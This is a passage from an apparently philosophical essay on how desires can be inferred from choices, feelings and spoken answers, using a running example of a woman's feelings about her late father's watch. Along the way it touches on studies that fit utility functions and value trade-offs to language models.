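He also gives special treatment to preferences about who to be, which matter for many symbolic desires. Wanting to understand black holes is different from wanting somebody to understand them. Armstrong suggests that we might combine such identity preferences with a smoothed version of the minimum, instead of adding them up, so that doing very well by one can't easily make up for doing badly by another. Suppose Ana wants to be both a faithful daughter and a generous aunt:

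| What Ana does with the watch | Faithful daughter | Generous aunt | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps it in a drawer | 9 | 2 | 11 | 2 |
| Lends it to her nephew on special occasions | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 |

The sum favours the drawer, while the minimum favours lending. Choosing between these rules is part of describing what Ana wants, and Armstrong would let her preferences about the method influence the choice.

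Armstrong presented this as a research agenda, not a finished method. He acknowledged that identifying preferences with parts of a person's mental models is an assumption that observations can't establish. The last step also loses much of what makes the approach attractive, because the list of partial preferences includes Ana's desire to be a faithful daughter, but the final utility function keeps only the numbers that this desire helped to produce.

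### What feelings add

Williams (2023), in *Affect, desire and interpretation*, describes two people who make the same choices but have desires of different strengths. Bob hates running, but he hates most other activities even more. Bob* loves running and loves most other activities a little less. Both go running. Adding the same amount to all of Bob's utilities doesn't change his choices, so an observer can't tell from them whether he hates running or loves it. Similarly, an observer can't infer Ana's desire for her father's forgiveness from her choices, because it adds the same amount to the desirability of everything she might do.

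Williams holds that a person's beliefs and desires are those that make the best sense of how she is disposed to act, given her evidence. To distinguish Bob from Bob*, Williams also requires these beliefs and desires to make sense of her feelings. Williams links feelings to desires with the principle that pleasure or distress at believing something ought to match, in sign and strength, one's desire for that thing for its own sake. When they don't match, either the feeling or the desire may be wrong. For example, someone who enjoys other people's suffering should stop enjoying it rather than start wanting them to suffer.

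Feelings can also help to identify what a desire is for. In one of Williams's examples, someone sees a red flag flying over a castle, infers that his troops have captured it, and rejoices. He is pleased about the victory and doesn't care about the flag, which is only a sign of it. If a soldier were upset to see the flag burned a week later, when it was no longer evidence about the battle, it would probably matter to him as more than a sign. Similarly, we could tell Ana different things about the watch and see which ones upset her. If she is distressed to learn that her father never wore it, but not that it is worth less than she thought, she is more likely to be keeping it out of loyalty than for its resale value.

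Williams's principle applies only to things that a person believes have happened. Ana doesn't know whether her father suffered, so the principle doesn't yet connect her feelings to her desire about his death. If the nurse told her that he had suffered, her distress would show that she wanted him not to have suffered. Jeffrey's theory has the opposite limitation, because it can assign a number to this desire only while she is uncertain. We could use Jeffrey's theory to represent her hope before the nurse tells her, and Williams's principle to represent her regret afterwards.

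Feelings are an unreliable measure of a desire's strength, though. Williams discusses Sally, who devotes much of her life to campaigning against climate change but feels about as bad when someone cuts in front of her in a queue. Williams explains part of this mismatch by distinguishing how unpleasant a feeling is from how agitated it makes us, and treats the rest as irrational. An observer can correct for the mismatch because he has seen how much Sally gives up for each concern, but he would have no comparable evidence to correct his estimate of how much Ana minds about her father's last hours.

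### Evidence of a desire and the desire itself

A behaviourist may object that answering questions and crying at funerals are behaviour too. If Ana's desire about the past affects what she says, perhaps that desire is a pattern in behaviour, and we just defined "choice" too narrowly.

Suppose Ana can say either "I hope he forgave me" or "I don't mind whether he did", and that telling the truth is worth h to her. Neither remark changes the probability that her father forgave her, so v cancels as before. Her choice then depends on h, which she gets only from the remark she believes is true. Her remark is evidence about v because she has a belief about v and wants to be honest.

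Behaviour can be evidence of a desire without being the desire itself, just as a groan is evidence of pain but isn't the pain. Williams makes a stronger claim about feelings, that they are among the facts that make it true that someone has a desire of a certain strength. An observer who infers Ana's desire from her tears only needs the tears to be evidence of it. A mentalist can accept that all our evidence about other people's desires is behaviour in a broad sense and still deny that the desires are behaviour.

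The distinction also explains how someone can lie about what she wants. If wanting forgiveness were a disposition to say "I want it", an actor who recited the line every night would want it too. A behaviourist could exclude the actor by counting only what people would say sincerely, but speaking sincerely means saying what one believes, so the account would then depend on a state of mind.

Smart and colleagues quote a 2025 paper by Mazeika and colleagues, who fitted utility functions to language models' stated choices and found that more capable models conformed more closely to the axioms of utility theory. A behaviourist could conclude that these models have preferences in the only sense that matters, while a mentalist would want to know what produces the answers. Smart and colleagues doubt that the result is surprising, because developers train the models on the assumptions of rational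 choice theory.

### Insincere, mistaken and newly formed answers

If a person's words are only evidence of her desires, the strength of that evidence depends partly on how often people without a desire would claim to have it. Suppose a nurse thinks Ana is equally likely to care or not care how her father died. Among daughters in her position, 95% of those who care say so, but 80% of those who don't care also say they do, because the truth would sound heartless. Hearing Ana say she cares raises the probability that she does from 50% to only 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80), or 54%. If only 30% of the uncaring daughters would pretend in an anonymous questionnaire, the same answer there would raise it to 76%.

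An observer can do better with a model of why people shade the truth. *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses a model in which a speaker wants to inform the listener, to be kind, and to make a certain impression. People who want to be both informative and kind may describe a one-star cake as "not amazing". Even when people were told to be informative, the best-fitting model put a weight of 0.62 on the impression they made. In experiments like this, the researchers decide how good the speaker thinks the cake is, so they know what an honest answer would be. Nobody can set Ana's hopes about her father this way and then see how she reports them.

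People can also be sincerely mistaken about their desires. Someone who mistakes a symbolic motive for a practical one, as Nozick described, will probably give the practical one if asked. Ana might honestly say that she keeps the watch because it is comfortable. For symbolic desires, we can check such an answer against her choices, for example by offering her a more comfortable watch, but we can't check what she says about her father's death this way.

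Questions may even create the preferences they are supposed to reveal. Armstrong worried about this and wanted to use only questions that don't put people in an unusual state of mind. He would also give less weight to answers about extreme situations, where people's ordinary concepts may no longer apply. This seems sensible for questions about conscious plants, but discounting the answers to every unfamiliar question might also mean discounting Ana's deepest regrets.

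Suppose the nurse asks Ana whether she would rather her father had been asleep or awake when he died. She has never thought about it, and she says asleep. She may have discovered something she already wanted or made up her mind on the spot. The nurse could ask again a month later in different words. If Ana's answer changed, the first one probably didn't express a settled desire. But if she gave the same answer, she might only be remembering the preference she formed when the nurse first asked.
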